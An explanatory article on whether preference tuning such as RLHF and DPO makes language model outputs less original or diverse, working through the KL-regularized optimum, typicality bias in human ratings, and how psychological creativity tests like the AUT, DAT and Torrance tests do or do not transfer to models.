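# Measuring whether preference tuning reduces the originality of language model outputs

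## What would it mean for preference tuning to make a model less original?

Preference tuning is one stage in making chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers take a language model that already writes fluent text, collect judgments about which of its answers are better, and train it to give answers more like those. Many studies report that models become less original during this training, repeating the same joke, giving the doctor in every story the same name, and returning to the same few ideas. But these studies measure different things and call them all originality, and a model can lose one while keeping or even gaining another.

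### From base model to tuned model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. This procedure is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

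Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At t = 1, these stay the same. At t = 0.5, the program squares each number, which gives about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 after rescaling. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal. At temperatures close to 0, the program picks the most likely token almost every time.

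A base model has learned only to predict text. If asked for uses of a brick, it may list some or write more exam questions, since either could plausibly come next. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, and the result is a tuned model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning comes next. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The open Olmo 3 models went through this sequence, and their developers released a copy of the model after each stage, which allowed Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) to compare the stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

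Preference tuning has two main forms. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual steps. The SFT model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They usually assume that the probability of a labeller preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores (the Bradley–Terry model). If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one score is a point higher, that answer has a 73% chance. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving far from the SFT model.

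Rafailov and colleagues introduced the other form, direct preference optimization (DPO), to avoid most of these steps. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It uses no separate reward model but is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF.

### What "less original" can mean

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable in some way. The words they have used for this value include "useful", "effective" and "appropriate to the task at hand", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The usual reference for this "standard definition" is a 2012 article by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who define creativity as originality plus effectiveness.

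The second requirement matters a good deal for language models because raising the sampling temperature is enough to make their output novel. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) includes a two-sentence story about a doctor, sampled at a temperature of 1.4. The story is novel, but nobody would call it creative, because halfway through it breaks down into non-words and scraps of computer code.

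Runco argued in 2023 that AI requires an update to the definition of creativity, and he considers authenticity and intentionality the most useful additions for distinguishing human from artificial creativity. These additions help little in comparing a base model with its tuned version, because if machines lack intentions, both models lack them.

In the narrower sense, originality is how uncommon a single output is. This is defined only relative to a comparison set, and researchers have used several.

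An answer's originality can be measured against the prompt, existing text, or other answers. If the prompt is "brick", a scorer can measure how far the answer "pigment" is from it in meaning. This requires no other answers, but it also gives a high score to a reply that changes the subject. Comparing the answer with existing text tests whether its phrasing or idea has appeared before. A model trained on much of the web may impress readers with a use for bricks that it took from a forum post, and only a search of existing text would show this. Tests of human creativity more often compare an answer with other people's answers to the same question, so the score depends on who those people were and how many there were.

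The last comparison set is the model's own other samples. Output diversity is how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from each other. It is separate from how unusual the answers are by outside standards, because a model can give the same highly unusual answer every time.

A model can score high on originality and low on diversity. In an invented example, a hundred people each name one unusual use for a brick. Ninety of them name one of five common uses, with 18 people choosing each, and the other ten all name something different, including one who suggests grinding the brick into pigment. Two models then answer the same question ten times each. Model A suggests pigment every time, and Model B gives each of the five common uses twice. If originality is the share of people who did not give the model's answer, A scores 99% and B scores 82%. If diversity is the share of pairs of a model's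 answers that differ, A scores zero and B scores 89%, since 40 of its 45 pairs differ. If tuning turned B into A, researchers could truthfully report that it made the model more original or that it eliminated the model's diversity, depending on which measure they used.

GPT-5.4 is close to a real example of Model A. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave models the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the models they tested, but it put the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. They call the ability to produce words that are far apart within a list point creativity, and the ability to vary from one list to the next distributional creativity. No test in their study, including the DAT, significantly predicted how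 varied a model's answers to open-ended prompts would be.

Which of the two matters depends on how someone uses the model. A person who wants one good idea for a birthday party loses nothing if the model would have given everyone else the same idea. But repeated answers are a problem for a teacher with thirty essays on the same topic, all written with the same model, and for anyone who samples a model many times to pick the best result. The two are also connected over time, because if enough people use Model A, "grind it into pigment" will gradually stop being a rare answer among people as well.

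### Why narrowing is expected

There are theoretical reasons to expect preference tuning to make outputs more alike. If training maximised only average reward, the best possible model would always give the highest-scoring answer, or one of several tied for the top, because any lower-scoring answer would reduce the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

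RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the model it started from. This is the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of the logarithm of p_tuned(y) / p_base(y). It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the tuned model puts probability on answers that the base model rarely gave. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

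and the distribution that does this best is

p_tuned(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here y is a complete answer to a fixed prompt, p_base(y) is the probability that the base model gives it, and r(y) is its reward. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula follows from rewriting the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the model's current distribution and the one in the formula. KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest where the divergence is zero. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. DPO relies on solving the formula for r(y), which gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, so it does not need a reward model.

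For example, a prompt might have four possible answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The reward is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the rest, and β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the first answer's weight by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, which raises it from 0.4 to 2.96 and leaves the other weights unchanged. Dividing each weight by the new total, 3.56, gives probabilities of about 0.83, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.03. The chance that two independent samples are the same answer rises from 30% for the base model to 70% for the tuned model. The penalty prevents total collapse, because a model that always gave the first answer would score 0.54 on the objective, compared with 0.63 for this one.

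Only differences in reward affect the tuned model. If all four answers earned the same reward, each weight would grow by the same factor, the factor would cancel, and the tuned model would be identical to the base model. When only some answers tie, those answers keep the same proportions to one another. In the example, the ratio among the last three answers is 3 to 2 to 1 both before and after tuning.

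In practice, as Rafailov and colleagues note, the penalty is measured against the SFT model, not the raw base model. The formula therefore describes only the change from the SFT model to the preference-tuned model and leaves out any effect SFT had on the outputs. SFT has no comparable built-in tilt. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models could be more or less diverse than their target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

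The size of β determines how severe the narrowing is. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the first answer in the example takes more than 99.99% of the probability. Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range and work out its effect on a split vote. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers to which the base model gives equal probability, the rewards differ by log 4 under the Bradley–Terry assumption. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, which makes them roughly a million to one. Even a slight preference of 55 to 45 becomes about 88 to 12 at β = 0.1, and hundreds of millions to one at β = 0.01. Some of this may be welcome, since, as Slocum and colleagues point out, exaggerating the majority view removes noise when raters disagree out of carelessness. But it also removes variety when they disagree because two phrasings are equally good.

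Rafailov and colleagues say the KL penalty maintains diversity, while Slocum and colleagues say it causes the loss. They disagree less than it seems, because any penalty leaves more variety than none, but at the usual strengths it leaves far less than the base model had. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a model that collapses onto a few answers is often a correct solution to its training problem. In such cases, more computing power or better optimisation would not help, because the correct solution itself has little variety.

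Real training may also narrow the outputs on the way to that solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised learner that maximises average reward step by step. Each step changes an answer's score in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Two equally good answers have the same advantage, so the one that is already more likely gets a bigger increase and pulls ahead. This drift requires some worse answers, because if all rewards are identical, every advantage is zero. A KL penalty also works against the drift, but not every developer uses one. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the final reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty.

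### Typicality bias

All of this implies that outputs will become more alike, but not that they will become more ordinary. If the reward of 1 goes to the fourth answer in the example, which the base model chose a tenth of the time, the tuned model will choose it 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1. The outputs then have almost no diversity, but the typical output is one the base model seldom produced. A mild reward for a rare answer can even make the outputs more diverse. If the fourth answer earns 0.5 and β is 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.34, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.23, which are more even than before.

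For tuning to favour the commonplace, then, the rewards have to favour it, or at least not favour rare answers by enough. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that they do favour it. Their hypothesis, typicality bias, is that people who compare answers lean towards familiar text regardless of its merit. They draw on psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to take easily processed text for true and good. (The paper's title refers to a prompting technique that they offer as a remedy.)

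Their model splits the reward in two:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log p_base(y)

The first term is the real merit of the answer. The second uses the base model's probability as a stand-in for familiarity, and α is the weight that raters give to it. Put this into the formula for the optimum. The exponential of (α/β) × log p_base(y) is p_base(y) to the power α/β, and it joins the p_base(y) that was already there:

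p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so among answers of equal merit the tuned model behaves like the base model at a lower temperature. With α and β both at 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities of the four answers go from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. A temperature of 0.5 had the same effect on the four tokens earlier. Tuning now reduces variety even among equally good answers, and it does so by favoring those that were already common, which makes the model less original in both senses.

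The bias also means that an unusual answer must be better by a larger margin to become as likely as a more common one after tuning. Its true reward must exceed the common answer's by (α + β) times the logarithm of the ratio of their base probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the case without bias, where the margin is β times that logarithm. If the base model gives the unusual answer a quarter as often as the common one and β is 0.1, the margin is 0.14 without the bias and 0.83 with a bias of α = 0.5. A more accurate reward model would not remove the bias, because the bias is in the judgments that the reward model is supposed to reproduce.

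The evidence that raters have such a bias comes mainly from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and finds that the answer that is more likely under a base model tends to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α are 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, and an advantage of one standard deviation in likelihood raises the odds of the better rating by 42 to 47%. In a further check on four preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52 to 62% of pairs, though one of those datasets was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people.

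However, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more probable text may be better written. Part of the estimated α could therefore reflect quality. The ratings also concern helpfulness, and people who prefer familiar text in helpful answers may not prefer it in poems.

The size of the effect is even harder to determine. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of N tokens, the average is the total divided by N, so the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βN). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 if α is treated as a weight on the whole answer, which would remove almost all variety, but only about 1.06 if α is treated as a weight on the average and answers are a hundred tokens long. The HelpSteer result is decent evidence that the bias exists, but very little evidence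 that it is strong enough to explain the repetition people notice in tuned models.

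## How do psychologists measure originality in people?

Researchers commonly measure the originality of language models with tests that psychologists wrote for people, according to Schapiro and colleagues. Some of these tests ask for a list of ideas or words and score how unusual the list is. Psychologists also ask people who know a field to judge finished poems, stories or collages. Users of both methods call the results creativity scores, but the scores depend on different comparison sets, and a person who does well on one measure may be close to average on another.

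### The Alternative Uses Task

In the 1950s the psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished convergent thinking, which looks for the single best answer to a problem, from divergent thinking, which produces many possible answers. His best-known test of divergent thinking is the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), which asks for uses of a common object, such as a brick.

Time limits and instructions vary between studies. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, gave students two minutes for each of five objects and told them to "list as many (and varied) uses as you can". Participants in *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements* had three minutes and were told that the uses should be new and original. Someone trying to be original may leave out a use like "doorstop" that someone aiming for a long list will write down. Hennessey, Amabile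 and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, report that people score higher on creativity tests if the experimenter tells them that creative answers will be valued.

Researchers usually take four scores from the answers. Fluency is the number of sensible uses. Flexibility is the number of categories those uses fall into. Closing a bag with a rubber band and bundling wires with one count as a single category, because both tie things together. Elaboration is the amount of detail. *The Effect of Dopaminergic Replacement Therapy on Creative Thinking and Insight Problem-Solving* describes a scheme in which "a doorstop" scores zero and a doorstop that keeps a door from slamming in a strong wind scores two. The fourth score is originality, and psychologists disagree about how to calculate it.

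### Rarity and ratings

Psychologists can score an answer's originality by how rare it is in the sample or by having people rate it. The table applies both methods to an invented study in which 200 people list uses for a brick, including Ana, who gives three answers, and Ben, who gives seven. The rarity points follow the rule that Olson and colleagues used: none for an answer that more than 10% of the sample gave, one for 3 to 10%, two for 1 to 3%, and three for less than 1%. The ratings run from 1 (not original) to 5 (very original).

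| Use for a brick | Share of sample | Rarity points | Rating | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | 60% | 0 | 1 | Ben |
| Doorstop | 35% | 0 | 2 | Ana, Ben |
| Stand on it to reach something | 9% | 1 | 2 | Ben |
| Break a window | 8% | 1 | 2 | Ben |
| Lift it for exercise | 7% | 1 | 3 | Ben |
| Prop up a shelf | 6% | 1 | 2 | Ben |
| Anchor a toy boat | 2% | 2 | 3 | Ben |
| Heat it to warm a bed | 2% | 2 | 4 | Ana |
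| Grind it into pigment | 0.5% | 3 | 5 | Ana |
| Boil it for soup | 0.5% | 3 | 1 | Someone else |

Rarity and ratings mostly agree here, but not about the soup. Only one person suggested it, so it earns as many rarity points as the pigment, although it is useless. In practice, scorers would probably strike it out before counting, which means that even rarity scoring needs some human judgment. Scorers also have to decide which answers are the same. If they treated standing on the brick and propping up a shelf as one idea, "raise something", up to 15% of the sample would have given it and it would earn nothing. Two raters who scored rarity independently for Olson and colleagues produced originality scores that correlated at between .64 and .89, depending on the sample. (A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relationship.)

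Researchers must choose which threshold to use. *Automated Graphic Divergent Thinking Assessment* reports no consensus on how to score originality. It describes one rule that rewards only answers given by a single participant and another that rewards any answer with a frequency below 5%. Under the first rule, Ana gets one point and Ben gets none. *Entropic Movement Complexity Reflects Subjective Creativity Rankings of Visualized Hand Motion Trajectories* gives the conventional cut-off as 20%, which would give Ana two points and Ben five.

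A rarity score also depends on who else took the test. Olson and colleagues point out that opening the card slot of a smartphone was once a rare use for a paper clip and is now one of the most common. The number of people matters too. Forthmann, Paek and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests*, concluded that typical samples of 100 to 200 people give unacceptably imprecise scores, particularly for highly original answers. Suppose one person in 200 in the wider population would think of pigment, a rate that deserves three points. In a sample of 200, Ana gets those points only if none of the other 199 people has the same idea. The chance of that is 0.995 to the power 199, or 37%, so 63% of the time she gets two points or fewer for the same answer.

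Ratings avoid this problem, since a rater can call the pigment original without counting how many people thought of it. They replace it with another, because raters have different experience and different taste. Agreement is usually decent. In *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements*, the agreement between two trained raters on individual ideas was between .69 and .78, depending on the object. The work is slow, however, and researchers increasingly give it to software. One such program, OCSAI, agrees with human raters at r = .81, according to Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*

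### Longer lists get higher scores

Ben scores higher than Ana when scorers add up either the rarity points (six to five) or the ratings (15 to 11), although most people looking at the table would say that Ana had the more original ideas. Ben's totals are higher because he gave more answers, most of them fairly ordinary. Every extra answer adds to a summed rating and is another chance to say something rare.

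Psychologists noticed this problem soon after 1965, when Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan published an influential set of tests that rewarded unique answers. Paul Silvia later reanalysed their data and found a correlation of .89 between fluency and uniqueness. With a correlation that high, the originality score adds little information beyond the length of the list. The correlations between originality and fluency were lower in the unscreened student samples of Olson and colleagues, at .59 and .63. But *Creativity across the lifespan*, which added up raters' creativity scores for each person's ideas, warns against interpreting such a total separately from fluency.

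One remedy is to average the scores, which puts Ana ahead by 1.67 to 0.86 on rarity and by 3.67 to 2.14 on ratings. But averages penalise people for adding a reasonable idea to a good list. If Ana also suggested propping up a shelf, her rarity average would fall to 1.5. Another remedy is to divide the number of rare answers by the total number of answers. With the 20% cut-off, this gives Ana 67% and Ben 71%, so Ben is ahead again, because the rule treats breaking a window and grinding pigment as equally rare. *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments*, by Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues, compares sums and averages with newer methods such as snapshot scoring, in which a rater gives the whole list a single score. Asking everyone for the same number of answers removes the problem of comparing lists of different lengths.

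### The Torrance tests

In the 1960s E. Paul Torrance developed the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a longer set of tests based on Guilford's idea of divergent thinking. People write their answers in the verbal form and draw them in the figural form. Scorers look for much the same qualities as in the AUT, and uniqueness is again hard to separate from fluency. The typical correlation between the two was .88 in the large sample used to set the tests' norms.

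Schools and researchers often combine the results into a single creativity score, although Torrance advised against it. In 1990 he reported a correlation of only .06 between the verbal and figural forms, which suggests a reason for his advice. A person's score on one form is almost no help in predicting their score on the other.

### The Divergent Association Task

The DAT asks people for ten nouns that are very different from each other in all their meanings and uses. Olson and colleagues designed it so that the score would not depend on human raters, a comparison sample or the number of answers a person gives. People have four minutes, though most need about a minute and a half. The instructions rule out proper nouns, technical terms and objects people can see around them.

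A program then looks up an embedding for each word, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Olson and colleagues used GloVe, a set of embeddings computed from the text of billions of web pages, in which words that people use in similar contexts have similar numbers. The program compares two words by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and the semantic distance is one minus the cosine. The score is the average distance over all pairs of words, times 100:

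DAT = 100 × [sum of (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)) over all pairs] / [n(n − 1)/2]

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the embeddings of two different words, and n is the number of words. The program uses only the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs, so it can still score a response with a few spelling mistakes.

For example, one participant's list included "hippo", "jumper" and "machinery". The distances are 0.85 between hippo and jumper, 1.02 between hippo and machinery, and 0.96 between jumper and machinery. The average is 0.943, and multiplying by 100 gives these three words a score of 94.3. Another participant's list included "arm", "eyes" and "feet", which have distances of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58 and a score of 57.7. Scores for full lists usually lie between 65 and 90, with an average of about 78. When 50 people took the test twice, two weeks apart, their two scores correlated at .73.

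Since the score uses only the person's own words, it does not depend on who else is in the study, but it also does not measure how rare an answer is among participants. If everyone in a study wrote the same seven words as the hippo participant, everyone would score 95. The task also sets no problem or topic that the words must fit, so it does not directly test whether an answer is useful or appropriate. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this, and that people can raise their scores by deliberately choosing rare words.

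### Asking people who know the field

In the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT), observers judge the creativity of finished work. The psychologist Teresa Amabile set out the technique in a 1982 paper. According to Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, that paper defined something as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Appropriate observers are people who know the domain, and they decide for themselves what creativity consists of.

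A typical study asks people to make a paper collage or complete a short poem, then has a panel of judges rate the creativity of all the results. According to Hennessey and colleagues, including Amabile, every judge must have some experience of the domain, work alone, and rate the pieces in a different random order. The researcher gives the judges no criteria and no training in how to apply the scale. The judges rate the pieces against one another rather than against the best work in the field, because otherwise nearly everything by ordinary participants would land at the bottom of the scale. When researchers first use the technique for a task, they also ask the judges to rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal, so that they can check whether the judges are calling work creative just because they like it or find it well made.

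Only after the ratings are in does the researcher check whether the judges agreed. The original formula for the reliability of a panel is

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between pairs of judges. Hennessey and colleagues usually accept 0.70 or more. Ten judges whose ratings correlate at only .3 reach 0.81, while three such judges reach 0.56. A large panel can therefore have a reliable average even though any two of its members often disagree.

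Hennessey and colleagues go further and equate agreement among judges with validity. By definition, a collage is creative if suitable judges independently call it creative, so the choice of judges is very important. When 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the same 205 poems, the non-experts disagreed among themselves and their ratings did not match the experts'. For simple collages, though, both children and adults have given reliable ratings. More expertise does not always help. Hennessey and colleagues describe a study in which students saw clear differences in creativity among their own three artworks and those of their peers, while professional artists saw none.

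Judges' ratings can also depend on what they are told about the maker. In an experiment by Hennessey, students rated collages by children and adults. Some were told the makers' real ages, some were told reversed ages, and some were given no information. Both groups that were told ages gave higher ratings than the group that was not.

Judges compare the pieces in front of them, so a rating has no fixed meaning outside its batch. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, describe it as a level of creativity relative to the other products in the sample, at a particular time and place. A student's haiku might average 6 out of 7 among other students' haiku but only 2 in a batch of prize-winning poems. Two batches that judges rated separately could both average 4 even if every poem in one was better than every poem in the other. To compare two groups of writers, a researcher has to mix their work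 into one batch and give it all to the same judges, preferably without saying who wrote what.

### Do the tests predict creative achievement?

Olson and colleagues' main evidence for the DAT is that people who do well on it also tend to do well on the AUT. In two student samples, of 141 and 285 people, DAT scores correlated with AUT originality at .32. The correlations were higher, at .50 for originality and .51 for flexibility, among 57 students in the smaller sample who seemed to have followed the instructions and used no special strategy. Because this group was small, the 95% confidence interval for the originality correlation is wide, from .28 to .68.

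Fluency probably explains some of the correlation between the DAT and AUT originality. In the larger student sample, the DAT correlated almost as strongly with AUT fluency (.30) as with AUT originality (.32). Controlling for fluency, using the published correlations, lowers the correlation with originality to about .18. In a later study, participants gave only one use for each of two objects, so they couldn't score higher by listing more uses, and the correlation was only .13. Olson and colleagues attribute the drop to the shortened test's lower precision, which is plausible, but removing the effect of fluency would also lower the correlation.

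AUT scores, in turn, need to correlate with creativity outside the laboratory. Schapiro and colleagues report that meta-analyses found a correlation of about .17 to .22 with self-reported creative achievement, and they cite another study that found almost none. If scores and achievement are both normally distributed, a correlation of .2 means that someone in the top half on the test has a 56% chance of being in the top half for achievement, compared with 50% if the two were uncorrelated.

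The main meta-analyses of this question are Kyung Hee Kim's, from 2008, and an update by Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues, *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement*. Both cover divergent thinking tests in general. The studies in the update, for example, also used the Torrance tests and the Wallach and Kogan tests. Their measure of achievement is not entirely solid either, because many of the studies rely on checklists in which people report what they have done.

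This evidence is even more indirect for the DAT. If the DAT were related to achievement only through what it shares with the AUT, its expected correlation with achievement would be its correlation with the AUT multiplied by the AUT's correlation with achievement, which is between .05 and .11. The true correlation could be higher, but the DAT's correlation with the AUT isn't enough to show that.

Psychologists disagree about why the correlations are so low. Silvia and colleagues argued in 2008 that the evidence for a general creative ability should be stronger after fifty years, and they blamed the scoring. Baer (2008), in *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution*, agrees about the evidence but rejects their explanation. He argues from his own studies, which used the CAT to assess what people made, that there is no general creative ability to find. If a talent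 for poetry does not carry over to collages, then a list of uses for a brick cannot predict both, however carefully psychologists score it. Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, say that divergent thinking tests have little validity and recommend the CAT instead.

Some evidence suggests that scoring matters too. *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?* reports results for a short version of the Torrance tests scored in two ways. Scores based on the test's manual correlated with creative achievement at .15 (not statistically significant), while CAT ratings correlated at .32. This favors Silvia's side, since only the scoring differed. But the confidence intervals overlap considerably, and even a correlation of .32 leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in achievement unexplained.

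Defenders of the tests, including Runco and Selcuk Acar, reply that divergent thinking should be treated as an indicator of potential. Achievement also takes training, persistence, opportunity and luck, which a two-minute test can hardly measure. Intelligence tests predict creative achievement no better. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) combined 30 studies and found a correlation of .16. Checking whether a test measures potential also takes years. Torrance's 1969 study, one of the earliest that Said-Metwaly and colleagues included, compared the scores of 46 gifted pupils with their creative achievements seven years later.

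The defence is reasonable, but it makes the tests harder to check. If most people never get the chance to use their potential, even a good test of it would correlate only weakly with achievement, as a poor test would. To tell good tests from poor ones, psychologists need an outcome closer to the ability itself, such as the quality of the ideas people produce when they all have the same task, time and materials. The CAT can measure that quality in one domain at a time.

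## Do human creativity tests measure the same thing in a language model?

Each person who takes a creativity test usually contributes one set of answers. A language model can take the same test a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers have to decide whether to count the model or each sample as a participant. They also need evidence that a score means the same thing in a model as in a person. Both problems affect comparisons between a base model and its tuned version. In the one direct comparison on the Divergent Association Task (DAT), the average score rose after tuning, but the answers became far more repetitive.

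### What counts as a participant?

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, treat each model as one participant. They gave the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) to 102 people and 22 models, but used only seven models in the main analysis, each from a different developer, so that closely related models would not count as separate participants. Each participant listed uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. The originality score was the semantic distance between the object and the uses listed for it. Models averaged 0.711 and people 0.696, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

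Wenger and Kenett then compared participants with one another by turning each participant's full list of uses for an object into a single embedding and measuring the distance between lists. The average distance was 0.738 between two people's lists and 0.459 between two models' lists. Some of this gap came from shared phrasing, since it shrank when they kept only one-word uses (0.850 for people, 0.708 for models). Telling the models to be bold and offering them $200 for the highest score raised their distance to 0.576, still well below the human figure. So asking seven companies' chatbots for ideas produces less variety than asking seven people, although the average originality scores are nearly the same.

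The t-test for the difference in variety overstates the strength of the evidence. It treats every pair of lists as a separate observation, even though each participant belongs to many pairs, so it has 10,078 degrees of freedom from only 109 participants. The gap is large enough that the conclusion probably stands, but the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁰ means very little. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns about a closely related mistake, pseudoreplication, in which researchers analyse a model's individual responses as if they came from independent participants. A thousand samples from one model can describe that model very precisely, but they don't show whether other models behave the same way.

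Researchers need many samples from each model, because a study that ran the test only once per model could rank the models in almost any order. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) ran the Divergent Association Task (DAT) 100 times on each of 14 tuned models and converted every score to a percentile of human scores. Individual runs ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th. GPT-4.5 averaged the 75th percentile, yet 6 of its 100 runs scored below the human median.

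The usual solution is to average each model's samples and compare the averages. This uses the correct unit of analysis, but it discards information about how much the samples differ from each other.

### Equal scores, unequal traits

Suppose a model and a group of people have the same average score. To conclude that they are equally creative, a researcher needs measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. In the simplest case,

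expected score = a + b × trait

where a is the score of a respondent with none of the trait and b is the number of points that each unit of the trait adds. In an invented example, a is 60 and b is 3 for people, while a is 75 and b is 1 for models. A person and a model who both score 78 then have trait levels of 6 and 3. The model gets most of its points from something other than the trait, such as a large vocabulary.

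According to Lin, nobody can interpret a difference between human and model averages until both a and b are shown to match, a condition called scalar invariance. Ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 5, need a similar condition on the thresholds between them. The same can apply to comparisons between models. A formal test requires several items that measure the same trait, but the DAT produces only one score per list, so the evidence on creativity tests is mostly indirect. It suggests that the scores work differently in models.

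The most direct evidence comes from *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which compared 481 people's lists of uses for a brick or a knife with 481 matching lists generated by GPT-5-mini. The study measured how far each list's ideas fell outside the common clusters in the pooled answers, and an automatic scorer rated each list's originality. Among people, lists with ideas further outside the common clusters received higher originality scores, with a standardised slope of 0.45. Among GPT-5-mini's lists, the slope was −0.11. Those lists all came from one model, so the result could be specific to it. But when the study used one list from each of 66 models, the slope was −0.01 for the models and 0.66 for people.

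A high originality score indicates unfamiliar ideas in a person's list but not in a model's. Moon and colleagues cite earlier work in which models repeated a few underlying ideas but varied their wording enough to earn high ratings. The automatic scorer may be part of the problem, since human raters who saw many of the lists together might notice the repetition.

Models' scores are also distributed differently from people's. All 14 models that Haase and colleagues tested beat the average person on the AUT, but only 3 of their 1,061 responses reached the human top 10%. A typical human sample of that size would have produced about 106. Domanti and colleagues likewise found that ChatGPT-4o's originality scores clustered around the average of 81 students. They also mapped how the model and the students associate words. People with more flexible networks of associations tend to have more original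 ideas, but ChatGPT-4o had a more rigid network than the less creative students and still scored higher than they did.

Small changes to the prompt can change a model's score by more than the differences researchers want to study. Haase and colleagues gave each model two versions of the DAT instructions, which differed only in whether they named the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged the 49th percentile without the name and the 78th with it, while a small distilled DeepSeek model fell from the 33rd to the 23rd. Naming the test may help some models recall published answers or advice about it, but it seems unlikely to make Claude more creative.

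### High scores from simple programs

The DAT score depends only on the distances between words, so a program can optimize for it directly. Schapiro and colleagues wrote one that picks a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the unused noun that is least similar, on average, to those already chosen. Over 120 runs, it averaged 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for the 55 tuned models in their study.

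These three numbers are not quite on the same scale. The human average uses GloVe embeddings alone, because only final scores were available for people, while the other two average the results from three sets of embeddings. On GloVe alone, the 55 models' published scores average about 84.5, so their lead over people is closer to six points than three. Either way, a few lines of code that do no creative thinking score well above both groups.

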